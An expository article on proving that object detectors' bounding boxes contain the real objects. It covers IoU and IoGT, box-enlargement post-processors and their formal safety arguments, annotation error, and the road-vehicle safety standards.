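# Proving that an object detector's boxes contain the real objects

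## What it means for a detector's box to contain an object

An object detector locates and classifies the objects in an image or in the point cloud that a laser scanner (lidar) records. It usually marks each object's location with a bounding box, which is a rectangle in an image or a cuboid in three dimensions. Most current detectors are neural networks that learn from images in which people have drawn such boxes. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use detectors to find obstacles.

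A detector's box contains an object if it includes the whole object. A vehicle that steers by the boxes needs containment because it can hit any part of an object that sticks out of its box, though for many other purposes a roughly correct box is good enough. A detector alone does not guarantee containment. Several research groups have worked on ways to add the guarantee, usually by enlarging the boxes and then arguing, by proof or by statistics, that they are big enough.

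### From the image to the planner

A detector's raw output is a long list of candidates, each with a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). Two filters shorten the list. The confidence threshold discards every box that scores below a chosen number. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates, since a network tends to propose several boxes for the same object. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a second threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. In *Unaligned but Safe*, Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) set both thresholds to 0.5 in their experiment with a detector from the widely used YOLO family.

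Either filter can delete a real pedestrian. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, a correct box that scores 0.48 is discarded. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) describes one way to choose the threshold, by searching on validation data guided by the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed objects and gives a missed pedestrian no extra weight. Suppression can delete correct boxes in crowds, where the boxes of two people standing close together overlap so much that one looks like a duplicate. On CrowdHuman, a benchmark of crowded scenes, *Order Matters* (2026) reports that suppression with an overlap threshold of 0.7 can remove correct boxes and lower average precision by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 leave more duplicates. The average loss is small, but each correct box removed can leave a real person undetected. Some newer detectors, such as the one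 *YOLO26* (2025) describes, skip suppression and output non-redundant boxes directly. In either design, enlarging the remaining boxes does not make up for a missing one.

The remaining boxes go to the planner, which computes the path to drive. In a full driving system, a tracker, which links detections across frames, and a trajectory predictor usually sit in between. A planner can treat each box as the full extent of the object. One example is the *Object Collision Estimator* in Autoware.Auto, an older version of the open-source driving system Autoware. At each point on the planned path, this module places a box the size of the vehicle and tests whether it overlaps any obstacle's box, with all boxes flattened onto the ground. If it finds an overlap, it cuts the path off just before that point and sets the final speed to zero. If the algorithm itself fails, the module should return an empty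 path and the vehicle should make an emergency stop. But a box that is too small does not count as a failure. If part of an object is on the path but its box does not reach that far, the module finds no overlap and the vehicle keeps to its path.

When a box cuts off part of a pedestrian, the planner can treat that part as free road because nothing in its input marks the space as occupied. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) give this reason for calling such a box unsafe in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) divide a walking robot's surroundings more finely into free, occupied and unknown space, where unknown space includes whatever the robot cannot see, such as the floor behind a chair. They also count a misdetection whenever any part of an obstacle lies outside the predicted boxes, because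 the robot may then treat that part as free space.

Real planners often keep some distance from the boxes. The Autoware Foundation's newer *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* stops the vehicle a set margin short of an obstacle, and also reacts to obstacles within a set lateral distance of the path. If a box cuts off part of an object, such a buffer makes up for it as long as the missing part is narrower than the buffer. The people who set the buffer may not know how wrong the boxes can be, and so whether it is wide enough. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that separate companies often develop the detector and the planner for mass-produced cars, which makes it hard to agree on buffers.

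There is some evidence that planners are sensitive to detector errors. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate the mistakes of three camera-based 3D detectors, then searched its plausible mistakes for ones that would mislead a planner. The planner was a trained network that received 3D boxes and a map of the scene, and its collision rate rose by up to 85%. That figure does not describe ordinary driving, because the search deliberately looked for bad cases. The mistakes included missed and invented objects as well as misplaced boxes.

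### Overlap and containment

To say how good a box is, one needs something to compare it with. That is the label, the box that an annotator or a simulator assigned to the object. Write $P$ for the predicted box and $G$ for the label. The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,G)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(P\cap G)}{\mathrm{area}(P\cup G)}$$

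The IoU of two boxes runs from 0, when they share no area, to 1, when they coincide. In an example from *VerifIoU* (2024), a predicted box of area 6 and a labeled box of area 9 share an area of 1, so together they cover $6+9-1=14$ and their IoU is 1/14.

Liao and colleagues argue that safety calls for a different measure, intersection over ground truth (IoGT), which divides by the area of the label alone:

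$$\mathrm{IoGT}(P,G)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(P\cap G)}{\mathrm{area}(G)}$$

IoGT is the share of the label that the prediction covers. It equals 1 exactly when the prediction contains the label.

The two measures can rank the same pair of boxes in opposite order. Suppose a pedestrian's label is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, an area of 4,000 pixels. One detector outputs a box of the same size, but 8 pixels too far to the right. The box and the label share $32\times 100=3{,}200$ pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67 and the IoGT is 0.8. The box misses an 8-pixel strip along the pedestrian's left side, a fifth of the label's width. Another detector outputs a box 80 pixels wide and 120 pixels tall, with the same centre as the label. This box contains the whole label, so its IoGT is 1, but its IoU is only $4{,}000/9{,}600=0.42$.

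A higher IoU does not necessarily mean a safer box. The usual rule counts a prediction as correct if its IoU with a label exceeds 0.5. Under this rule, the box that cuts off the pedestrian's side is correct, while the box that contains the whole pedestrian is a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as missed. Cheng and colleagues draw the same contrast, assuming a planner that never enters the predicted box but keeps no buffer around it. Such a planner can hit a pedestrian who extends outside the box, but not one who is fully inside it. They therefore define a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the label, whatever the IoU.

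IoU still carries some information about coverage. The union of the two boxes is at least as large as the label, so for any number $a$,

$$a\le \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\mathrm{area}(P\cap G)}{\mathrm{area}(P\cup G)}\le\frac{\mathrm{area}(P\cap G)}{\mathrm{area}(G)}=\mathrm{IoGT}.$$

An IoU of at least $a$ therefore implies an IoGT of at least $a$. The converse is false, since the loose box has an IoGT of 1 but an IoU of 0.42. An IoU of at least $a$ also doesn't guarantee containment for any $a$ below 1. With an IoU of 0.9, a tenth of the label can lie outside the prediction, for example in a strip along one side.

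A weakness of IoGT is that a box as large as the whole image contains every label and so scores 1 each time. Liao and colleagues point out that a detector could likewise meet their safety requirement by placing all its predictions directly in front of the car, but the car would then never move. They therefore keep the accuracy measures alongside IoGT. Any method that enlarges boxes has the same weakness, so a guarantee of containment is of little use unless it comes with a measure of how much space the enlarged boxes take up.

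Neither measure depends on where the vehicle is, a criticism that *EC-IoU* (2024) makes of IoU. Missing a strip on the near side of an object lowers IoU by as much as missing an equal strip on the far side, although the vehicle is likely to reach the near side first. An image box also gives only an object's direction, so a prediction can contain a pedestrian's label in the image even when the estimated distance to her is wrong.

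Research papers mostly report mean average precision (mAP). *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) explains how to calculate it. Researchers vary the confidence threshold and plot the share of predictions that are correct against the share of labels that the detector finds. They then take the area under that curve for each class and average the areas over the classes. mAP gives no guarantee for a single object, because it averages over all the objects in a test set and counts a box as correct based on its IoU.

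A stricter version of the score doesn't help much either. The COCO benchmark averages the score over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which, according to *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022), encourages more accurate localization. Of the two boxes above, the one that cuts off part of the pedestrian counts as correct at four of the ten thresholds, while the one that contains her counts as correct at none. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes average precision as a tool for comparing algorithms, from which a developer can learn relatively little about the absolute performance of one configuration. Liao and colleagues compared published 3D detectors on nuScenes, a data set of driving scenes, and found that the more accurate ones were not necessarily safer by their containment-based measure.

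### The object, its label and the prediction

Data sets call the label "ground truth", which blurs the difference between a pedestrian on the road and the box that somebody drew around her image. This difference matters for every guarantee, because IoU and IoGT compare the network's output box with the drawn box, while the planner has to avoid the pedestrian herself.

Cheng and colleagues use separate symbols for the prediction, the label and the pedestrian's true location. If the prediction contains the label, and the label contains the pedestrian, then the prediction contains the pedestrian. The second premise depends on the annotators' work, so no analysis of the network can establish it. If a label stops short of an outstretched arm, a prediction can contain the label and miss the arm. A label that is too large does less harm, since containing it is more than safety requires. If the label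 fits tightly, containing the label and containing the pedestrian are equivalent, because an upright rectangle that covers every visible part of the pedestrian must also cover the smallest upright rectangle around her.

Most guarantees apply to the label, not to the object itself. Schuster and colleagues treat the label as the object throughout, and Liao and colleagues explicitly assume that labels have no errors. They also assume that there are as many predictions as labels, which excludes missed objects. Both assumptions are reasonable for a paper about the geometry of boxes, but a manufacturer who relies on the result has to justify them separately.

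A second difficulty with the label is that it exists only for recorded data. On the road, nobody has drawn a box around the pedestrian, so the system cannot compute an IoU or an IoGT for the prediction it is about to act on. Any assurance must come from work done beforehand and can take quite different forms.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A *conditional* guarantee assumes a stated bound on the detector's error and holds in every case that meets the bound. For instance, Schuster and colleagues prove that if a prediction and its label have an IoU of at least 0.5, then tripling the prediction's width and height about its centre always makes it contain the label. The proof uses no statistics and applies to boxes from any network. However, the guarantee depends on the bound being met, which the vehicle cannot check while driving.

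A *local* guarantee covers one given input and every change to it within a specified set. *VerifIoU*, for example, seeks a lower bound on the IoU that holds for a single image and all perturbations of it up to a stated size. Such a set is usually far too large to test image by image, so the method has to analyze the network's output for the whole set at once. An image outside the set needs a separate proof.

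With a *statistical* guarantee, the boxes contain the objects in new data with at least the probability the user chooses. Dixit and colleagues measure how far the boxes must grow to contain the obstacles in about 400 annotated environments. They then use conformal prediction, a method for setting margins from held-out labelled data, to choose an enlargement that covers every obstacle in a new environment with the desired probability. This method doesn't require a bound on the detector's error, but the new environments must come from the same distribution as the annotated ones. If the user chooses 90%, one new room in ten may still contain an obstacle that sticks out of its box, and the guarantee doesn't identify which room.

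Either a local proof or statistics can establish the premise that the conditional guarantee needs. If a local proof establishes an IoU of at least 0.5 for every permitted change to one image, the tripled box contains the label under all those changes. If at least 99% of new predictions reach an IoU of 0.5, then at least 99% of the tripled boxes contain their labels, and the overall guarantee is statistical.

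## Enlarging boxes by a factor measured on training data

Suppose a detector finds pedestrians reliably but draws some of its boxes too small. Retraining may improve the boxes, but it probably won't make every box contain its pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues therefore leave the network unchanged and add a post-processor, a fixed computation that enlarges every box after non-maximum suppression. They use the training data to measure how much the boxes have to grow. They then write out the safety argument for the post-processor in formal logic and find a gap in it.

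### Measuring the factor

Engineers run the trained detector on every training image and compare each predicted box with its label. For each box that does not contain its label, they record the smallest width and height factors that would enlarge it enough to do so. They keep the largest width factor and the largest height factor in the data set. On the road, the post-processor multiplies the width and height of every predicted box by these two numbers.

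The factor for a single box follows from its geometry. Let the predicted box have its centre at horizontal position $c$ and a width of $w$, and let the label run from $l$ to $r$. If the box grows equally on both sides, it contains the label horizontally once half its new width reaches the more distant of the label's two edges. The smallest sufficient width factor is therefore

$$k_w=\max\left(1,\ \frac{2\max(c-l,\ r-c)}{w}\right),$$

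and the height factor has the same form. Take the 40-pixel-wide pedestrian from the previous section, whose predicted box had the right size but sat 8 pixels too far to the right. With the label running from 0 to 40, the box runs from 8 to 48 and has its centre at 28, so it needs a factor of $2\times 28/40=1.4$. The box misses a fifth of the label but must grow by two fifths, because it also gains 8 useless pixels on the right.

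The example in Cheng and colleagues' paper has three predicted boxes. To contain its label, one must be 1.9 times as wide, and another must be 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall. The third already contains its label. The post-processor therefore multiplies every box's width by 1.9 and its height by 1.2, so each box, even the third, grows to $1.9\times 1.2=2.28$ times its original area. The width factor is well below the tripling that covers the worst case at an IoU of 0.5, but its reliability depends on the data used to measure it.

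The worst box in the training set determines the maximum. If that box is 20 pixels wide and its label ends 60 pixels from the box's centre, the width factor is 6 for every box the detector draws. Engineers could discard that box as an outlier, but the enlarged boxes would then no longer cover all the training labels. The maximum may also be too small for new images, because networks usually fit the images they learned from better. Cheng and colleagues say that the factor should exceed all the measured ones and allow for variation in the training data, but they give no rule for how much to add. The calibrated margins for railway signals, described in a later section, come from held-out images and have a stated probability of success.

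### The argument in logic

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams, with a goal at the top and supporting claims below it. Cheng and colleagues use one such notation, the Goal Structuring Notation, and at first support their goal with two claims:

- **E1:** The training data faithfully approximate the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system.
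- **E2:** On the training data, the enlarged boxes always contain the pedestrians' labels.
- **G1 (the goal):** In the ODD, the enlarged boxes always contain the pedestrians.

The argument sounds reasonable. To check it, the researchers translated each statement into a formula. Write $\mathrm{box}(d)$ for the enlarged box in image $d$, $\mathrm{label}(d)$ for the label, $\mathrm{person}(d)$ for the pedestrian's true location, and $\supseteq$ for "contains". E2 and G1 then become

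$$\text{E2:}\quad \forall d:\ \mathrm{Training}(d)\rightarrow \mathrm{box}(d)\supseteq\mathrm{label}(d)$$

$$\text{G1:}\quad \forall d:\ \mathrm{ODD}(d)\rightarrow \mathrm{box}(d)\supseteq\mathrm{person}(d)$$

G1 cannot be proved from E1 and E2, because E2 is about labels and G1 is about people. Suppose the vehicle only ever encounters its training images, so that E1 holds trivially. If one label stops short of an outstretched arm, as in the previous section's example, G1 can still be false while E2 is true.

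Cheng and colleagues closed the gap with two more claims:

$$\text{E3:}\quad \forall d:\ \mathrm{Training}(d)\rightarrow \mathrm{label}(d)\supseteq\mathrm{person}(d)$$

$$\text{E4:}\quad \forall A,B,C:\ (A\supseteq B\ \text{and}\ B\supseteq C)\rightarrow A\supseteq C$$

They then proved G1 in PVS, an interactive theorem prover in which a person chooses the steps and the program checks them. The proof first uses E4 to combine E2 and E3, showing that the enlarged box contains the pedestrian in every training image (E5). It then uses E1 to extend E5 to every image in the ODD, which gives G1.

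Of the two added claims, E3 is much harder to support than E4. E4 is an elementary fact about rectangles. PVS needed it as an axiom only because the researchers had declared "bounding box" and "cover" as bare names, without coordinates from which the program could have derived it. E3 needs evidence about the labels. The order of the proof makes E3 easier to check. It combines E2 and E3 before moving beyond the training set, so E3 only has to be checked on images that have labels.

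The PVS version also simplifies the problem by assigning exactly one predicted box and one pedestrian to each image, so it cannot represent a pedestrian whom the detector misses altogether. It does not include the factors 1.9 and 1.2 either. The proof works for any post-processor that satisfies E2, so all the evidence for those particular factors has to come from the measurements.

### How much E1 assumes

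E1 was the hardest claim to formalise, since "faithfully approximate" can mean many things. Cheng and colleagues chose a version that they call "extremely strong", for ease of understanding:

$$\forall R,F,H:\ \big[\forall d:\mathrm{Training}(d)\rightarrow R(F(\mathrm{dnn}(d)),H(d))\big]\rightarrow\big[\forall d:\mathrm{ODD}(d)\rightarrow R(F(\mathrm{dnn}(d)),H(d))\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{dnn}(d)$ is the network's original box, $F$ is any transformation of that box, $H$ is any rule that assigns a box to an image, and $R$ is any relation between two boxes. In words, anything true of the detector on all the training images is also true of it on all images in the ODD. To obtain G1, the proof sets $R$ to containment, $F$ to enlargement and $H$ to the pedestrian's true location.

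Taken literally, E1 can be true only if the training set already contains every image that the vehicle will ever meet. Suppose instead that the ODD includes an image that is not in the training set. Let $H$ assign one box to that image and a different box to all other images, and let $R$ hold only when its second box is the one that all the other images get. Then $R$ holds on the whole training set and fails on the new image, which contradicts E1.

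This doesn't ruin the proof, because the proof uses E1 for only one choice of $R$, $F$ and $H$. One could replace E1 with the statement that if the enlarged boxes contain the pedestrian in every training image, they also do so in every image of the ODD. That could be true of a real detector, but it would be very hard to support with evidence, since it fails if even one box on the road falls short by more than the worst box in training.

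Cheng and colleagues mention that E1 could also be read in terms of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory that bounds how often a learned rule fails on new data. This weaker claim would be easier to support, but G1 would also have to be weakened to containment for all but a small share of pedestrians. The researchers leave this to future work, along with the search for measurable evidence that the training data represent the ODD.

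### Confidence in an argument with a missing claim

Some safety engineers attach a degree of confidence to each claim in a diagram and calculate the confidence in the goal, for example with Dempster-Shafer theory, a set of rules for combining evidence. Cheng and colleagues point out that any gap in the diagram carries over into these calculations. If engineers are 100% confident of E1 and E2, they may use Dempster's rule to conclude that G1 is 100% certain, although G1 does not follow without E3. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated confidence is only an upper bound.

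Adding a necessary claim to an argument can lower the engineers' confidence that all its claims hold, but never raise it. For example, if they are 95% confident in each of E1 and E2, and treat the two as independent, they are about 90% confident that both hold. If they then discover that the argument also needs E3, and are 80% confident in that, the figure drops to 72%.

The bound applies to how much support the argument gives G1, which differs slightly from the probability that G1 is true. Even if a label is too small, the enlarged box may reach past it and contain the pedestrian, depending on how wrong the label is.

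### Do labels contain the objects?

Checking E3 directly requires a second, more detailed record of where each object is. Murrugarra-Llerena, Kirsten and Jung, in *Can we trust bounding box annotations for object detection?*, found such a record in Pascal VOC 2012, a data set of everyday objects in 20 categories. For 2,913 of its images, annotators drew boxes by hand and also marked the pixels that belong to each object. The researchers computed the tightest upright box around each set of marked pixels and paired it with a hand-drawn box. They excluded six images in which the two records had different numbers of objects, leaving 6,909 pairs.

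Only 66.09% of the hand-drawn boxes contained the whole tight box, so about a third cut off some pixels that another annotation includes in the object. Roughly 95% of the corner differences were within 16 pixels horizontally and vertically, but some were hundreds of pixels.

The figure of a third overstates how many labels are dangerously wrong, because a label that is one pixel short counts as a failure. Some of the differences reflect disagreement about what to include. In one image, the person who drew the box left out a cat's tail and the person who marked the pixels included it. In another, a person is partly hidden, and the box covers the body while the marked pixels include the separately visible hands. But a hand outside the box is a problem for a planner even if the annotator had a sensible reason to leave it out. Under E3, *every* training label contains its pedestrian, which is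 far from true of these labels.

Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung, in *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, studied a larger collection, comparing many of the original boxes in COCO with another team's corrected versions. After matching the boxes and dropping pairs with an IoU below 0.1, they had 284,392 pairs. Some coordinates still differed by about 500 pixels, in images at most 640 pixels across, so they removed statistical outliers and kept 165,840 pairs with an average IoU of 0.89. That is close to the 0.87 they cite from a comparison of 50,000 boxes drawn by different people.

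Removing outliers suited their purpose of modelling ordinary imprecision. But this step removed 42% of the matched pairs, which matters for a safety argument because a factor based on the maximum depends on such extremes. Many of the outliers may be wrong matches, for instance where one original box covered a group of objects that have separate boxes in the corrected version. The corrected boxes come from only five categories and, as Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung acknowledge, can also contain errors.

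Their results also weaken guarantees that start from IoU. The quantity $1-\mathrm{IoU}$ obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\text{prediction},\text{object})\ \ge\ \mathrm{IoU}(\text{prediction},\text{label})-\big(1-\mathrm{IoU}(\text{label},\text{object})\big).$$

If a prediction has an IoU of 0.5 with the label, and the label has an IoU of 0.89 with the object's true box, the inequality guarantees only that the prediction's IoU with the true box is at least 0.39. The guarantee is weaker for small objects. For objects less than 32 pixels wide and tall, Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung measured an average IoU of 0.80 between original and corrected boxes, which lowers the guaranteed IoU to 0.30. For objects at least 96 pixels wide and tall, the average was 0.97.

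### What a few pixels do

Size matters because annotators' errors do not shrink in proportion to the object. Suppose a label stops $e$ pixels short on one side of an object that is $w$ pixels wide, and the detector reproduces the label perfectly. The box is then $w-e$ pixels wide, and the object's uncovered edge lies $(w+e)/2$ pixels from the box's centre. To reach that edge, the box needs a factor of

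$$\frac{w+e}{w-e}.$$

The table applies this to a pedestrian 70 cm wide and 175 cm tall, both far from the camera and close to it, with a label that stops 6 pixels short.

| | Far away (20 × 50 pixels) | Close by (160 × 400 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the missing strip | 21 cm | 2.6 cm |
| Share of the width lost, if the error is at the side | 30% | 3.75% |
| Width factor needed | 1.86 | 1.08 |
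| Share of the height lost, if the error is at the top | 12% | 1.5% |
| Height factor needed | 1.27 | 1.03 |

Before enlargement, none of the boxes in these cases contains its whole object. Enlarging them by the factors of 1.9 and 1.2 fixes three of the cases, but leaves part of the distant pedestrian's head outside the box. The detector's box for that pedestrian matches the label, so it has no error by the standard of the training data. The label is 44 pixels tall, and multiplying its height by 1.2 adds only 4.4 pixels at the top, where 6 are missing.

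This calculation is generous because it assumes the whole enlargement can compensate for error in the label. When a prediction falls short of its label, some of the enlargement is needed just to reach the label's edge. For the training box that determined the width factor, the enlarged box only just reaches that edge, so any part of the pedestrian beyond it stays uncovered.

Engineers could bring E3 closer to true by moving the sides of every label outward before measuring the factors. A margin of 16 pixels on each side would cover about 95% of the corner differences that Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues found. However, it would widen a 20-pixel label to 52 pixels, so even a perfect prediction of the original label would need a width factor of 2.6. The post-processor would then apply that same factor to every box, including those of nearby pedestrians. Correcting the labels of small objects,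 or measuring the factors against pixel-level outlines, would probably be better.

### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

Carmakers have to fit an argument like this into a wider safety case. The most relevant standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise without any fault in the vehicle, because a function's specification or performance is inadequate. One cause ISO gives as an example is the inability to perceive the environment correctly, and a box that is too small fits this description well. ISO considers such causes particularly relevant to machine learning.

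Under ISO 21448, manufacturers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, modify the function where necessary, evaluate both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and continue to monitor for problems after release. The post-processor is one such modification. The measurements behind E2 concern scenarios already recorded, and E1 has to cover the unknown ones. The standard's aim is the absence of *unreasonable* risk, a weaker goal than G1, so a manufacturer could replace "always" with a sufficiently low failure rate.

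Cheng and colleagues complained that ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) gave only a high-level method and left the evidence open to interpretation. ISO has since withdrawn that edition and replaced it with the 2022 edition.

ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in vehicles specifically. It describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to build a "convincing safety assurance claim". One clause covers assurance arguments, including the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and the evaluation of the argument itself. Another covers the safety analysis, verification and validation of data sets, where evidence for E3 would belong. The document also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the argument while vehicles are in use, which matters for E1 because roads and traffic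 can come to differ from the training data. But it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so manufacturers still have to decide what would count as proof that their labels contain the pedestrians.

Both documents remain in force, but ISO is revising them. It marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, and the second edition had reached the working draft stage by July 2026. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. Work began in June 2026 on a technical report about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first projects for a series of full International Standards on AI safety in road vehicles, with definitions and concepts in Part 1 and general requirements in Part 2.

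## The enlargement factor that follows from an overlap bound

An enlargement factor measured on training images depends on which boxes those images contain. To avoid this, Schuster and colleagues start from a bound on the detector's error, for example that every prediction has an IoU of at least 0.5 with its label. They consider every pair of boxes that meets the bound and calculate how much enlargement the worst pair needs.

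Their theorem is about axis-aligned boxes, the usual kind in images. Let $a$ be a number greater than 0 and at most 1. If $\mathrm{IoU}(P,G)\ge a$, then the predicted box $P$ contains the label $G$ once its width and height have grown by the factor

$$k=\frac{2-a}{a}$$

about its centre. No smaller factor is enough for every such pair. For $a=0.5$ the factor is 3, for $a=0.7$ it is 1.86, and for $a=0.9$ it is 1.22.

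### The proof

The prediction can overlap the label in many ways. For example, it can lie inside the label, stick out on one side, or cover it in one direction and fall short in the other. Schuster and colleagues avoid handling each case separately by working with the intersection $I=P\cap G$, which always lies inside the label. Because both boxes are axis-aligned rectangles, $I$ is too.

**The label is at most $1/a$ times as large as the intersection.** As the first section showed, an IoU of at least $a$ implies an IoGT of at least $a$, so

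$$\mathrm{area}(G)\le\frac{\mathrm{area}(I)}{a}.$$

**The label can be up to $1/a$ times as wide or as tall as the intersection.** Let $r_x$ be the label's width divided by the intersection's width, and $r_y$ the same ratio for the heights. Since $\mathrm{area}(G)=r_x r_y\,\mathrm{area}(I)$, the product $r_x r_y$ is at most $1/a$. Both ratios are at least 1 because the intersection lies inside the label, so $r_x$ can reach $1/a$ only when the heights are equal. With $a=0.5$, the label can be twice as wide as the intersection if their heights are equal, but it cannot be both twice as wide and twice as tall.

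**The overhang is worst when the boxes align on one side.** Write $x$ for the width of the intersection. The label extends beyond it by at most $x(1/a-1)$, counting left and right together. Enlargement adds the same amount on both sides, so the hardest case is the one in which the entire overhang is on the right and everything added on the left is wasted. The half-width of the intersection then has to grow from $x/2$ to $x/2+x(1/a-1)$, which is a factor of

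$$k=1+2\left(\frac1a-1\right)=\frac{2-a}{a}.$$

The same argument works for the height.

**The result passes from the intersection to the prediction.** The vehicle has no access to the intersection, so the post-processor has to enlarge the prediction. Let $p$ and $q$ be the half-widths of the prediction and the intersection, and $d$ the horizontal distance between their centres. The smaller of the two gaps between their sides is $p-q-d$, which is not negative because the prediction contains the intersection. After both boxes grow by $k$ about their own centres, the gap is

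$$kp-kq-d=(p-q-d)+(k-1)(p-q)\ge 0.$$

The enlarged prediction therefore still contains the enlarged intersection, and the enlarged intersection contains the label.

The pedestrian from the earlier examples shows why a smaller factor is not enough. Her label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. If the detector finds only her left half, and its box is 20 pixels wide and 100 tall, the IoU is 0.5. The label's right edge is 30 pixels from the box's centre, and the box's half-width is 10 pixels, so the box must be enlarged by a factor of 3 to reach that edge. A factor of 2.9 would leave it one pixel short. The same construction works for any $a$, with a predicted box that covers a share $a$ of the label's width.

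### What a factor of 3 costs

In this example the enlarged box is 60 pixels wide and 300 pixels tall. Its area is nine times that of the prediction and four and a half times that of the label. The extra height isn't needed here, since the prediction already had the right height. But the post-processor has to add it because the prediction could have missed the lower half of the pedestrian instead.

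Every other box triples too, including the accurate ones. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide drives in the middle of the next lane, the lanes are 3.5 m wide, and the detector's box fits the car perfectly. Seen from behind, the tripled box is 5.4 m wide and ends 0.8 m from the centre of the automated vehicle's lane. If the automated vehicle is also 1.8 m wide, it extends 0.9 m from the centre, so a planner that never enters a box could not pass the car. If the engineers could rely on an IoU of 0.9, the enlarged box would be 2.2 m wide and leave plenty of room.

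Engineers can also begin with the enlargement they can afford. Solving the formula for the IoU gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{2}{1+k}.$$

A factor of 1.5, for example, is safe for every prediction with an IoU of at least 0.8. Schuster and colleagues suggest using the minimum IoU for the chosen factor as the threshold when evaluating a detector, so that a detection counts as correct only if the post-processor is sure to make it contain the label. The usual threshold of 0.5 guarantees this only if the vehicle enlarges its boxes by a factor of 3. The measured factors in the previous section, 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, require an IoU of 0.91, because the whole error could be in the height, which has the smaller factor.

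### A weaker premise is enough

The proof uses the IoU bound only to show that the IoGT is at least $a$, so the theorem also holds under the weaker premise $\mathrm{IoGT}\ge a$.

The table shows how much this can matter for the two boxes from the first section. For each box, it lists the factor computed from the IoU, the factor computed from the IoGT, and the factor the box actually needs.

| Predicted box | From IoU | From IoGT | Needed |
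|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right size, 8 pixels too far right | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Too large, contains the label | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the bound is on IoU, the enlargement factor is largest for the box that needs no enlargement, because IoU falls when a box is too large as well as when it is too small. Liao and colleagues cite the theorem as an analytical way to expand 2D boxes, and note that it and most related work rely on IoU. The proof supports their preference for IoGT.

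The factor also drops if the detector is known never to draw a box narrower or shorter than the label. Let the prediction have width $W$ and let the label stick out by $o$ on one side. The label is at most $W$ wide, so horizontally the two boxes share at most $W-o$, and together they cover at least $W+o$. The IoU cannot exceed the ratio of these lengths, which gives

$$a\le\frac{W-o}{W+o},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=1+\frac{2o}{W}\le\frac{3-a}{1+a}.$$

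For $a=0.5$ the factor is 1.67 instead of 3, and the area grows by a factor of 2.8 instead of 9. Most of the enlargement in the original theorem is needed for predictions that are too small, and any given factor also adds less to a small box. A detector trained to draw its boxes slightly too large might suit this kind of post-processor better, though the engineers would have to show that its boxes are never too small.

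### The corners of the enlarged box

Schuster and colleagues end with a list of open problems, one of which is to find a less conservative expansion. Some of the enlarged box is clearly superfluous. Suppose the label extends past the prediction by a share $u$ of the prediction's width on the right and by a share $v$ of its height at the top. The label is then at least $1+u$ times as wide as the intersection and at least $1+v$ times as tall, so

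$$(1+u)(1+v)\le\frac1a.$$

With $a=0.5$, a label that extends a full width to the right ($u=1$) cannot extend upward at all. A label that extends equally far in both directions can extend by at most $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, of the width and height. At the corner of the tripled box, $u=v=1$ and the product is 4, which exceeds the limit of 2, so no label that meets the bound can reach it. The same is true for every $a$ below 1, because the product at the corner is $1/a^2$ and the limit is $1/a$.

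Together, the permitted labels cover a cross with curved inner corners. Its area is $1+\frac4a\ln\frac1a$ times the prediction's, or about 6.5 times for $a=0.5$. The tripled box has nine times the prediction's area, so more than a quarter of it can never contain any part of the object.

Two rectangles centred on the prediction can take advantage of this, but a single rectangle can't because it has to reach the end of each arm of the cross. One of the two would be 3 times as wide as the prediction and 1.83 times as tall, and the other 1.83 times as wide and 3 times as tall. Any point outside both would have $u$ and $v$ above 0.41, which the inequality rules out. Together the two rectangles cover 7.6 times the prediction's area, about 15% less than the single rectangle. A planner that already checks its path against a list of boxes would only have to check a longer list.

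### Boxes in three dimensions

3D detection is also on the list of open problems, but the extension to axis-aligned cuboids is straightforward. IoU compares volumes, and the proof has a third ratio $r_z$ for the depth, with $r_x r_y r_z\le 1/a$. Any one of the three ratios can still be as large as $1/a$ while the others are 1, so the factor is again $(2-a)/a$. The half-detected pedestrian example also carries over, so no smaller factor is enough. With $a=0.5$, though, each side grows by a factor of 3 and the volume by a factor of 27.

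The premise is also harder to meet in 3D. Suppose a prediction has exactly the right size but is shifted by a tenth of its length along every axis. The IoU is then 0.68 in 2D and 0.57 in 3D, for which the formula gives enlargement factors of 1.94 and 2.49. In both cases, a factor of 1.2 would be enough to contain the object.

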